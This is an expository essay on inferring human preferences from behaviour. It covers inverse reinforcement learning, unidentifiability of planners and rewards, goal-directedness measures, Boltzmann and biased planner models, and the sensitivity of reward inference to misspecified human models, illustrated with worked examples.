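The example works well partly because it has only two possible rewards. If there are 100 actions and exactly one is rewarded, a planner could be perfect for 99 of the possible rewards but take action 1 when action 7 is rewarded. This planner scores 0.99, so the prior hardly penalises the claim that a person who took action 1 wanted action 7. A similar planner exists for every other action the person might have wanted.

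We can add up all the planners exactly. With n actions, the probability that she takes the rewarded one is

e^(k/n) / (e^(k/n) + n - 1).

For n = 2 and k = 4 this is 0.88, as before. For n = 100 and the same k it is 0.0104, barely above the 0.01 she would get by choosing at random. The observer would have to raise k to about 660 to get back to 0.88.

The score averages over all the rewards a planner might have been given, but the observer needs to know how well the planner serves the person's actual reward. The average-score prior doesn't include the natural assumption that someone who can plan for 99 goals can also plan for the hundredth. Penalising complex planners would add this assumption, because each arbitrary exception takes extra code.

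### Why the fully rational planner wins

No planner is more competent than a fully rational one. Paired with a reward for doing whatever the person did, a fully rational planner fits any behaviour. Under a prior based only on competence, this pair therefore ranks above every explanation that includes a biased planner.

An observer could penalise such a reward for its complexity, since it contains the person's whole policy. But if the penalty applies only to the reward, planners with arbitrary exceptions again go unpenalised. If it applies to the planner and the reward together, it barely affects the fully rational pair, which *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* lists among the simplest explanations of human behaviour. A biased account can win only if it is shorter by enough bits to make up for its lower score, so the observer needs an assumption like Kokotajlo's hypothesis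 that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the behaviour.

Without that, the observer records people's biases, such as the chocolate bidder's anchoring, as values.

### The exercise class again

The example of the woman who books an exercise class and then watches television shows how this affects advice. To score her possible planners, suppose exercise is worth +6 or -6 tonight and +8 or -8 tomorrow, with all four combinations equally likely. Booking and television are worth 0. The present-biased planner halves future rewards, as before, and books only if the class looks worthwhile at noon.

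| Exercise tonight, tomorrow | Rational planner earns | Present-biased planner earns | Anti-rational planner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| -6, +8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| +6, -8 | 0 | 0 | -2 |
| +6, +8 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| -6, -8 | 0 | 0 | -14 |
| Average | 4 | 3.5 | -4 |

If k is 1 and the rewards in the three accounts of her evening are equally likely beforehand, the rational account has a probability of 0.62, the present-biased one 0.38 and the anti-rational one about 0.0002. The prior nearly rules out the anti-rational account, which nobody believed. But an assistant that acts on these probabilities would leave her on the sofa, because that is worth 0.62 on average and getting her to the class she booked is worth only 0.13. With the earlier illustrative weights, which favoured the present-biased account, taking her to the class was worth 1.0 and leaving her alone 0.2.

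Raising k to make the prior more decisive makes this worse. With k = 10, the prior favours the rational account over the present-biased one by about 150 to 1.

The scores also depend on which rewards we draw. The present-biased planner does badly only when a cost comes before a larger benefit, so if every draw were like the first row, it would score 0 and the rational planner would score 2. We might try to use evolution to choose the draws. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the related idea that many biases were good uses of limited thinking in ancestral environments, which could provide a prior over human planners. They expect this to be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

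### Agents and devices

Researchers in a related area measure how much a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of any goal. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can attribute goals to something when doing so helps us predict it. An observer could use their measures to choose the reward that makes the behaviour look most goal-directed.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of a system. A device follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent tries to maximise a reward. With equal prior probabilities,

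P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over possible goals and M_d is its probability averaged over possible rules. In planner-reward terms, a device is much like the indifferent pair.

Their agents take a best action with probability 1 - ε and some other action with probability ε, and every value of ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If there are two actions and exactly one of them is best at each of T steps, the probability of the behaviour for a given goal comes to

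1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)],

where T⁺ is the number of times the system took the best action and C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. Suppose a mouse moves towards some cheese 9 times out of 10. The formula gives 1/110 if it wants the cheese. If it wants to avoid the cheese, it took the best action only once, and the formula again gives 1/110. The tie arises because the prior allows an ε of 0.9, which describes an agent that nearly always gets things wrong. If we assume instead that ε is below 1/2, the odds become about 170 to 1 that the mouse wants the cheese. The assumption that agents err less than half the time does all the work here.

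Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with four balloons as possible goals. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about 4 in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was a device was about 1 in 1,000. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough.

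Another test shows how much the result depends on the assumed planner. The triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards another. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, the odds were about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device. Allowing agents to switch goals occasionally changed the odds to about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes an attempt to extend this kind of measurement beyond small grids, using a policy's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

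### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, don't compare agents with devices. They measure how much better we can predict a policy by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. For a Markov decision process, their measure for a utility function U (a reward function, in the terms used here) is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a) - log(1/n) ) ].

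Here E is an average over the behaviour π produces, the sum runs over π's decisions, a is the action taken, and n is the number of available actions. The policy π_β belongs to a noisily rational planner, which takes better actions more often, and β sets how much more often.

In their example, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it -1, and a mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best-fitting β is log 2, which predicts the mouse's choices with exactly the right probabilities. The average log probability is then -0.50, compared with -0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

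Because β can be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a signed version of the score, which is negative for any policy that does worse than random. An observer who picks the reward with the highest signed score assumes that people do better than chance at getting what they want.

This measure describes the woman's evening poorly if U depends only on whether she exercises. Suppose that if she hasn't booked, she can choose between two television channels in the evening. The β that best predicts booking and then staying in is infinitely negative, which gives her a score of log(4/3), or about 0.29, out of a possible 1.39. She comes out as someone who weakly avoids exercise, since no value of β describes a person who wants the benefit but can't face the effort. If U can also depend on booking and watching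 television, she gets the full 1.39, because a reward for exactly those actions predicts them perfectly.

In the same way, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the set of utility functions is rich enough. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer leave actions out of the utility functions, and they mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative. But leaving out actions also rules out the possibility that she likes booking classes for its own sake.

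One of their experiments suggests another problem with choosing the highest-scoring reward. In a grid with a cliff, they widened the goal from one square to as many as four and measured the best policy for each version. The true reward's score fell as the task got easier, since doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The best score over all the utility functions they searched stayed higher, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if those were its only goal. An observer who chose the highest-scoring reward would infer a narrower goal than the true one.

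### Goals that are hard to achieve

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed a definition that deals with both the reversed reward and the reward for one's own actions. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some beliefs ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that earns at least as much as π does satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g.

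C measures complexity, including both program length and running time, and D measures how far the beliefs ζ depart from a default simplicity prior ζ₀. A goal gets a high g if it is simple to state but matching π's performance on it is hard. For example, winning at chess gets a high g when π is a strong chess program.

A reward for doing whatever π does is about as complex as π, so it gives a g of about 0. Reversing the sign of a reward that π pursues well also fails, because almost any simple policy would do at least as well at the reversed goal. This definition allows any planner, but the behaviour has to be good at achieving the goal. On the present-biased account, the woman's evening is not evidence of intelligence in pursuit of fitness, because "book the class and go" is a very short policy and gets her more of what she wants.

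Kosoy conjectured that highly intelligent agents have well-defined goals. Under this conjecture, if two combinations of beliefs and utility both gave a policy a high enough g, the best policy for one would do almost as well by the standards of the other. Kosoy presented this in opposition to Armstrong's claim that preferences can't be deduced from behaviour alone, but later thought the formal version was false, though another version might hold. Even a true version would apply only to highly competent agents, but the planner matters most where people are not competent.

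An observer who assumes that an agent is competent can still be unsure what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent maximises a reward the observer can see, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it is observed. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose effects depend on blood pressure, and two possible internal models of the AI match all the observations exactly. If a second drug then fixes the patient's blood pressure, the expected rewards of the two treatments are 0.2 and 0.8 in one model but 0.8 and 0.4 in the other, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, even knowing what it wants and that it is rational.

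## Assuming that people are rational or nearly rational

Most IRL algorithms avoid the need for a prior over planners by assuming a single planner. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists three common choices: full rationality and two closely related kinds of noisy rationality. All three fix the sign of the reward, because assuming that people tend to pick what is better for them rules out the anti-rational account.

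### From frequencies to rewards

Suppose a woman chooses every evening between an exercise class and television, and she watches television on 88% of evenings. If she were fully rational and liked television even slightly more, she would never go to the class. Her evenings at the class would have zero probability, so the observer would have to conclude that she likes the two exactly equally, which is implausible when she chooses television about seven times as often.

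Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes. It assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(b)), summed over all available actions b.

The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly she favours better actions. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks the best action. With only two options, the probability depends on the difference d between the reward for television and the reward for the class:

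P(television) = 1 / (1 + exp(-β × d)).

Setting this probability to 0.88 gives β × d = log(0.88 / 0.12), which is about 2. If β is 1, television is better by 2. If β is 2, it is better by 1. If β is -1, the class is better by 2, and she usually picks what is worse for her. Her choices determine only the product β × d, however many evenings the observer records.

The observer could try to estimate β from choices where the reward seems obvious. If the woman picks the larger of two sums of money 73% of the time when they differ by a pound, β is 1 per pound. But this assumes that she wants the extra pound.

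The formula also assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If television were better by 4 instead of 2, a woman with a β of 1 would choose it on 98% of evenings. An observer can therefore infer how much she prefers television from how often she chooses it, which would be impossible if she were fully rational. But some mistakes don't follow this pattern. A driver may misread a road sign just as often when the resulting detour is fifty miles long as when it is one mile. A Boltzmann observer would conclude that the driver hardly minds the extra distance.

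When actions have later consequences, the formula replaces an action's immediate reward with its total value, which discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step.

### Mistakes, hidden reasons or a taste for variety

Economists use the same formula in dynamic discrete choice, the study of preferences through sequences of choices, but they explain it differently. In their models the woman makes no mistakes. Each option's reward has a random part that she knows and the observer doesn't, such as a headache or a friend who is going to the class. If these random parts follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, her choices have exactly the Boltzmann frequencies.

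Another version, common in machine learning, gives the person a bonus for the entropy of her policy, which measures how varied her choices are. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the economists' model and the entropy model lead to the same choices when their scales match, so no record of situations and actions could distinguish them. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake. They mention Matejka and McKay's alternative reading, in which the entropy term represents what the person gives up to find out which option is better.

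An assistant deciding whether to interfere needs to know why her choices vary. Suppose the class is worth 0 and television 2, with a β of 1. If her evenings at the class are mistakes, she gets an average value of 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, and an assistant that keeps her at home every evening raises this to 2. If she has hidden reasons that average out to zero, she goes to the class only on the evenings when it is better for her. Her own choices then give her an average of log(e² + 1) = 2.13, and keeping her at home lowers this to 2. The assistant therefore can't use the choice formula alone to decide whether to interfere, and must also decide whether the randomness is a defect in her planning or part of what she wants.

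### What her choices leave open

Even an observer with the right planner and the right β can't recover the whole reward when choices have later effects. The remaining ambiguity is potential shaping. We assign a number Φ to each situation and change the reward for going from situation s to situation s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) - Φ(s).

The added terms cancel along any path, because whatever we add when she arrives in a situation, we subtract when she leaves it. The value of every plan that starts from the same situation therefore changes by the same amount, so her choices stay the same.

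In the rational account of the woman who books a class and stays at home, she gets a reward of 1 for signing up. We can ignore discounting and set Φ to -1 for an evening with a booking and 0 everywhere else.

| What she does | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Signs up | 1 | 0 |
| Watches television after signing up | 0 | 1 |
| Goes to the class after signing up | -2 | -1 |
| Doesn't sign up, watches television | 0 | 0 |

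The original reward describes someone who likes to book classes, and the shaped one someone who likes to skip them. Each plan has the same total in both columns, so her behaviour fits either reward.

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is the only ambiguity in the economists' model. As Kang restates their theorem, two rewards lead to the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ by such a potential. The theorem requires the observer to know the discount factor and how actions change the situation. Here γΦ(s′) is averaged over the possible next situations.

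Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an explicit formula for all the rewards that fit. For any function v that assigns a value to each situation, there is exactly one reward that produces the observed policy π and gives those values:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) - γ × (the average of v(s′) after taking a).

The observer is free to choose v because the action frequencies supply fewer independent numbers than there are rewards to find. With 100 situations and 5 actions in each, there are 500 rewards. The frequencies in each situation have to add up to 1, so they supply only 400 independent numbers. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each situation.

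If we set v to 0 everywhere and β to 1, the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often she takes it. Television gets log 0.88 = -0.13 and the class gets log 0.12 = -2.12. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator and point out that it fits any observed behaviour perfectly. Fixing the planner has excluded the anti-rational account, but it still allows this noisy version of the greedy pair, in which a person is rewarded for doing whatever she does.

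The ambiguity is even larger for a fully rational person. Skalse and Abate describe the changes to her reward function that leave her best policies the same. We can assign any value to each situation and then make the actions she avoids worse by any amount.

They also prove which changes to the reward preserve the ranking of all policies. These are potential shaping, multiplying the reward by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. For example, if the class has a good teacher half the time, rewards of 4 with the good teacher and 0 with the other give the same ranking as a reward of 2 with either.

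### Fixing one reward in advance

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by choosing an anchor action in each situation and assuming they know its reward. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the economist assumes.

Kang's proof that this is enough goes in three steps. Take β as 1 and the anchor's reward as 0. The logarithms of her choice frequencies show how much better or worse each action is than the anchor, counting everything that follows. The frequency of the anchor itself then gives an equation for the value V of each situation,

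V(s) = γ × (the average of V(s′) after the anchor) - log π(anchor | s),

which has only one solution. Finally, subtracting the discounted future value from each action's total leaves its immediate reward.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, because a suitable reward can still represent any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions about new policies. Both are right, but about different uses of the anchor. If we assume that television is worth 0 every evening, we select the original reward in the table and exclude the one in which the woman enjoys skipping classes. This does no harm while the gym stays as it is. But the assumption is a claim about what she wants, and her behaviour at this gym gives us no reason to believe it.

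Some predictions hold despite the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, who found important kinds of policy change whose predicted effects don't depend on the anchor.

### Watching her in more than one environment

Suppose the gym introduces a waiting list, and the woman learns that people on it never get a place. Under the original reward, joining the list is still worth 1 to her, because she likes to sign up. Under the shaped reward, joining is worth 0, because she has no class to skip. With a β of 1, she would join on 73% of days under the original reward and 50% under the shaped one. The two rewards predicted the same behavior before the gym had a waiting list, but now we can tell them apart by how often she joins it.

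Cao and colleagues make this precise by proving that we can recover a reward up to an added constant if we observe two agents who share it in environments that differ enough. Observing agents with different discount factors can also work. An agent's choices reveal a mixture of immediate reward and expected future reward, and we can separate the two if the future part changes while the immediate part stays the same.

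We can't change a person's discount factor, so the second method would need two people who want exactly the same things but differ in patience. A deadline may be easier to arrange. As it approaches, less of the future remains, so one person's behaviour at different times provides some of the variation that a difference in patience would. Cao and colleagues prove that this can be enough if the reward doesn't change over time and the observer already knows what the final situation is worth. The observer needs to watch only d + 1 steps in one simple case, where each action has only one possible result and the person can stay where she starts and can reach every situation within d steps.

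The number of environments an observer needs depends on how freely she can choose them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an algorithm for an observer who can place the agent in any environment. The number of environments it needs grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations the reward is defined on and ε is the accuracy. Doubling the number of situations therefore adds a fixed number of environments.

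These results depend on the assumed planner. Cao and colleagues take β as known and positive, which rules out the anti-rational account in advance. Without that assumption, observing people at any number of gyms could not rule it out. The reward must also stay the same across environments, which would not hold for someone who comes to dislike the gym because of its useless waiting list.

The observer usually has to assume what the person believes as well. Economists often assume rational expectations, which means that her beliefs about the effects of her actions match the real probabilities. If we know the reward instead, we can infer the person's beliefs from her actions. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players. Because the players presumably want to win the game, the researchers could infer what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affected their chances.

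When the observer can't vary the environment, she needs some rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the observed behavior. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, report no general consensus on which rule to use. Some methods choose the reward that makes the observed policy beat the next-best one by as much as possible. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may change over time, where the ambiguity arises again at every step. They look for the reward that changes least often, and give an algorithm that finds it exactly in a reasonable time. They also consider rewards built from as few features as possible.

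Simplicity is more useful here than it was for choosing a planner and reward together. With the planner fixed, the negated reward is still just as simple, but it no longer explains the same behavior. A simple reward can still be wrong, since someone's tastes may really change every week.

### The same assumption in training language models

Developers of language models often use a version of Boltzmann rationality to learn which answers people like. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

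P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β set to 1. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. If people prefer answer A 88% of the time, its score is 2 higher than B's, just as television's reward was 2 higher than the class's. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change them.

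The formula treats all variation as noise around a shared score. Suppose 88 people out of 100 always prefer A and the other 12 always prefer B. None of them makes a mistake, but the formula gives the same score difference of 2 as if all 100 mildly preferred A and chose with some randomness. A developer who treats the 12 choices of B as errors will train the model to ignore what a minority actually prefers.

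Systematic errors in people's choices become part of the reward model's score. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 1, but people overrate the long answer by 2 because of its length. They will then choose the long answer 73% of the time, and the reward model will score it higher by 1. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind makes the score more precise but doesn't correct the error.

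### When the assumed planner is wrong

In the present-biased account of the woman's evening, the class is really worth 2 more than television, but when she chooses, it seems 2 worse. If she also chooses with Boltzmann noise and a β of 1, she watches television on 88% of evenings. An observer who assumes ordinary Boltzmann rationality concludes that television is better for her by 2, when in fact the class is better by that amount.

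Skalse and Abate work out when assuming the wrong planner still gives a good enough answer. They first choose what counts as good enough, such as a reward with the same best policies as the true one, or one that ranks all policies the same way. They consider only assumed planners that would give a good enough answer if they were correct, and only behaviour that the assumed planner could produce. They prove that inference then always succeeds exactly when, whatever the person's reward, the person behaves as the assumed planner would under some equivalent reward.

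If a Boltzmann planner's real β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the inferred reward is twice the true one, which still ranks all policies correctly. An error in a positive β is therefore harmless. If we need the whole ranking, it is the only harmless error, because multiplying the reward by a positive number is the only change that preserves the ranking but affects Boltzmann behaviour.

If we need only the best policies, the Boltzmann planner works under much weaker conditions. The inferred reward always makes the person's most frequent action in each situation the best one. The observer therefore finds the right policies whenever that action really is best for her in every situation, even if her mistakes don't follow the exponential formula. The present-biased woman doesn't meet this condition because her most frequent choice is the mistake.

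If we assume that a fully rational person treats equally good actions alike, two rewards with the same best policies lead to the same behaviour. So under full rationality, no second planner satisfies the criterion.

An error in the discount factor can change which outcomes look better. Suppose someone with a daily discount factor of 0.5 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 4 in two days, since 4 × 0.5² = 1. An assistant that assumes a factor of 0.9 will infer that the later reward is 1 / 0.9², or about 1.23. If it can then get her either this outcome or another worth 2 on the same day, it will choose the one worth 2, which is worse for her.

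The observer can also be wrong about which options the person had, which is the subject of *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) by Freedman, Shah and Dragan. Suppose the exercise class is full on 76% of evenings and the observer doesn't know this. On the other 24%, the woman goes half the time, because she likes the class and television equally. She therefore watches television on 88% of evenings, and the observer wrongly infers a difference of 2 in favor of television.

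In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan used simulated decision problems, randomly generated, and a simulated driving task to measure how assuming the wrong planner affects reward inference. They compared an observer who knew the simulated person's bias with one who always assumed a Boltzmann planner with a β of 10. Assuming the wrong planner harmed inference much more than any difference between biases did. When the observer knew the bias, the bias sometimes even made the reward easier to infer.

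In one of their examples, a short-sighted person on a grid looks at most four steps ahead. She walks to a reward at the bottom because she can't see the one at the top. A Boltzmann observer assumes she considered both, and so concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

### How much harm a small error does

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human planning, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Skalse and Abate studied the size of the errors in their paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They measure the error in the planner by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is how much worse, in average log probability, the assumed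 planner predicts the person's actions than her real planner does. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters.

The discouraging theorem concerns actions on a continuous scale, like the position of a dial. For any record of behaviour and any assumed planner, the real planner could be arbitrarily close to the assumed one and the squared error in the inferred reward could still be more than half the largest possible. This holds even if every recorded action was the person's most likely one.

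In their example, the dial runs from 0 to 1, and the reward parameter, also between 0 and 1, represents which end she prefers. The observer sees her choose 1 and infers a parameter near 1. But people who prefer the low end might also have an enormous attraction to a tiny interval around 1, which can be so narrow that it hardly affects their behaviour overall. The true parameter may then be near 0, almost the opposite of what the observer inferred.

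Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to sit on exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. If we rule out such spikes, they can prove the encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence.

The number c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best-fitting value, and it must be positive for all the rewards under consideration. The bound holds because the true reward, combined with the wrong planner, predicts the data worse than the true reward and planner do, by exactly the divergence. Under the wrong planner, the inferred reward fits at least as well as the true one, but on average it can't predict better than the true reward and planner. The gap in fit between the two rewards is therefore no larger than the divergence, and c converts that gap into a distance.

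In the example of the woman's evenings, suppose television is better by 2 and her β is 1.1, but the observer assumes 1. The observer infers a difference of 2.2, so the squared error is 0.04, while the divergence is only 0.0019. If we know in advance that the difference is between -3 and 3, c is about 0.045 and the bound is 0.08, which is quite close to the real error. If the difference could be anywhere between -10 and 10, c falls to about 0.000045 and the bound rises to 83, though the real error is still 0.04. The guarantee becomes very weak when some of the possible rewards make a choice almost certain, because changing the reward then barely affects the fit.

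The present-biased woman doesn't contradict the theorem. Her divergence from ordinary Boltzmann rationality is 1.5, about 800 times larger than in the example with the wrong β, and the squared error is 16.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two particular errors. If a person acts on a discount factor of γ₁ and the observer assumes γ₂, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ - γ₂| / [(1 - γ₁)(1 - γ₂)].

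A similar bound holds for someone with false beliefs about the effects of her actions. Both bounds grow in proportion to the error, which is reassuring, but the numbers can be huge. With 5 actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula gives 500. That is too large to be useful in practice, so the case for optimism depends mostly on the experiments.

Several of these simulations took place on grids of 8 by 4 squares. A simulated person could walk past lava to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1. On 30% of moves, she went in a different direction from the one she chose. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too often. Others were short-sighted and preferred the nearer square. The observer assumed noisy rationality and had to infer the value of the goal. On all three grids, a small divergence from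 this assumption led to a small error in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Here the observer had to infer where the pad was. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the spacecraft sideways or hadn't finished learning the game.

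Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers first inferred the pad's position by assuming near-perfect play, then gradually mixed the imitation into the assumed planner. The inferred position improved steadily as the planner became more accurate, and there was no sign that a small error in the planner could cause a large error in the inferred reward.

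These tests were easier than inferring what a person wants from life, because the observer already knew that the players wanted to land on the pad and had only one number to find. Hong and colleagues also assume that, under the true planner, no other reward fits the data as well as the true one, which sets aside the ambiguity from potential shaping.

The condition on c can fail in ordinary problems too. The paper's example is a 3-by-3 grid where going up is the best move if an unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who keeps going up could therefore have either a low reward or a high one, and a small error in the planner might switch the observer's best guess from one to the other.

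## Building particular biases into the planner, or learning them

A planner that adds random noise to good decisions can't represent a mistake that someone makes every time. The natural remedy is to describe the mistakes people actually make and build them into the planner. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, a 2015 essay on Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this is the hard part of working out what people want, however much data we have. He was discussing a plan for controlling AI in which the machine observes what a user says and does, infers her preferences, and tries to improve the world according to those preferences.

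Christiano isolated the difficulty by imagining an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem because it leaves out every practical obstacle, and he thought researchers had made very little progress on the general case.

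Even a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to do what she would do, mistakes included. Any improvement on imitation has to come from a model of her mistakes, which the machine needs in order to decide which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to drop. Christiano expected such a model to be no easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour, because our decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He accepted that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

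One commenter objected that we may not need the whole list of mistakes. A short description of some human limitations might be enough to keep a machine from doing something catastrophic, even if it couldn't determine whether someone wanted a new city to be more like New York or Jakarta. That may be right, but the machine still wouldn't learn most of what the person wants.

### A walk past the doughnut shop

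The planner in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* allows for false beliefs and for plans that people later abandon. In the main example, Alice walks through a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. She passes the nearer branch, follows the shortest path to the café, and turns into the other branch on the way. This is a poor route whatever she wants, because she could have got a doughnut sooner at the nearer branch and she never reaches the café.

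The planner uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the discounting. It then chooses actions with Boltzmann noise. The planner can be naive, like the woman who books the exercise class, or sophisticated, meaning that it foresees the temptation.

Suppose k is 1, the nearer doughnut shop is one step from the start, the other is two steps away and the café is four. A doughnut is worth 10 and a meal at the café is worth V. At the start, Alice compares V/5 for the café with 10/2 for the nearest doughnut, so she sets off for the café only if V is more than 25. At the door of the other shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the café, two steps further on, is worth V/3, so she goes in only if V is less than 30. If she is naive and her choices contain no noise, her route implies that a meal at the café is worth between 25 and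 30.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman don't fix the planner in advance. They describe a person by a bundle θ, which contains her utilities for the restaurants, her beliefs about which are open, her discounting k, her noise level, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or consistent. Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ),

with every value of each component equally likely beforehand, within limits. For Alice's walk, they found that either the noise is very high or she is naive. If she is naive, she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not so much more that she could resist them.

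Alice's change of direction makes the bias detectable only under some assumptions about what she could want. This example assumes that she cares only about restaurants and that the two doughnut shops are equally good. Without those assumptions, a perfectly rational Alice could take the same route because she prefers the second shop or enjoys a longer walk. The noise parameter also ranges only from random choice to perfect choice, which excludes an anti-rational Alice. The inference treats her undiscounted ranking, with the café on top, as her real preference, but her route shows only that her ranking changes along the way, not which ranking an assistant should serve.

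False beliefs are another possible explanation for what someone does. Beth takes a long route to the café, avoiding the second doughnut shop as a sophisticated planner would. But the route also passes the noodle shop, which is closed. If Beth thought it was open, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of how much she likes noodles.

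Including the bias in the planner can even reverse the conclusion we would get by counting choices. In another example, someone goes to the doughnut shop twice and takes Beth's long route to the café once. A planner without time inconsistency implies that she prefers doughnuts and went to the café by chance. Evans and his coauthors' planner, which includes time inconsistency, gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. This probability rises if the observer starts out thinking that high noise is less likely, so it depends partly on how much unexplained error the observer allows.

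### Checking the answers against human judges

The researchers could not check what Alice really wanted, so they compared their results with the judgements of people who saw the same routes. In one experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the walker preferred the café. They then gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it.

In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without that evidence. Both they and the model then favoured explanations based on false beliefs and ordinary preferences over those based on time inconsistency. This may be because, with the made-up numbers, Alice reverses only if the café is worth between 25 and 30, and a prior that spreads its probability evenly gives little weight to such a narrow range.

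Fifty people also judged the case with two visits to the doughnut shop and one to the café, and 54% (±7 percentage points) thought the walker preferred the café. That is close to the model's 0.59, but also to an even split.

This comparison uses human judgement as the standard of correctness, so it supports the planner only if people are good at inferring what others want. Evans and his coauthors assume they are, at least in simple and familiar situations, and say that finding a different standard is a priority for later work.

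### People who misunderstand how things work

A person may also plan well but have wrong beliefs about how the world works. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that a person is noisily rational given her beliefs about what each action does. They watch her perform tasks whose rewards they already know, infer the beliefs that best explain her actions, and then use those beliefs to infer what she wants in new tasks.

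One task isn't enough to identify the beliefs. Suppose a player trying to steer towards a flag presses keys in a way that makes no sense. An observer who sees only this task could conclude that she thinks every key moves her towards the flag, which would explain any sequence of keys. If she then plays with the flag in other places, this explanation would require her to believe that the same key moves her in different directions, so the observer can reject it. Reddy and colleagues also try a prior under which she may be wrong about what each action does, but expects only results that some action could really produce. In simulations, more tasks made the inferred beliefs more accurate, and so did the prior when the person's beliefs weren't far from the truth.

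In a simulated grid, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of people with false beliefs, but succeeded once it used the beliefs inferred from the known tasks. An algorithm that learned rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than IRL with the inferred beliefs. The researchers connect this result with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. They say their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that this is usually too difficult.

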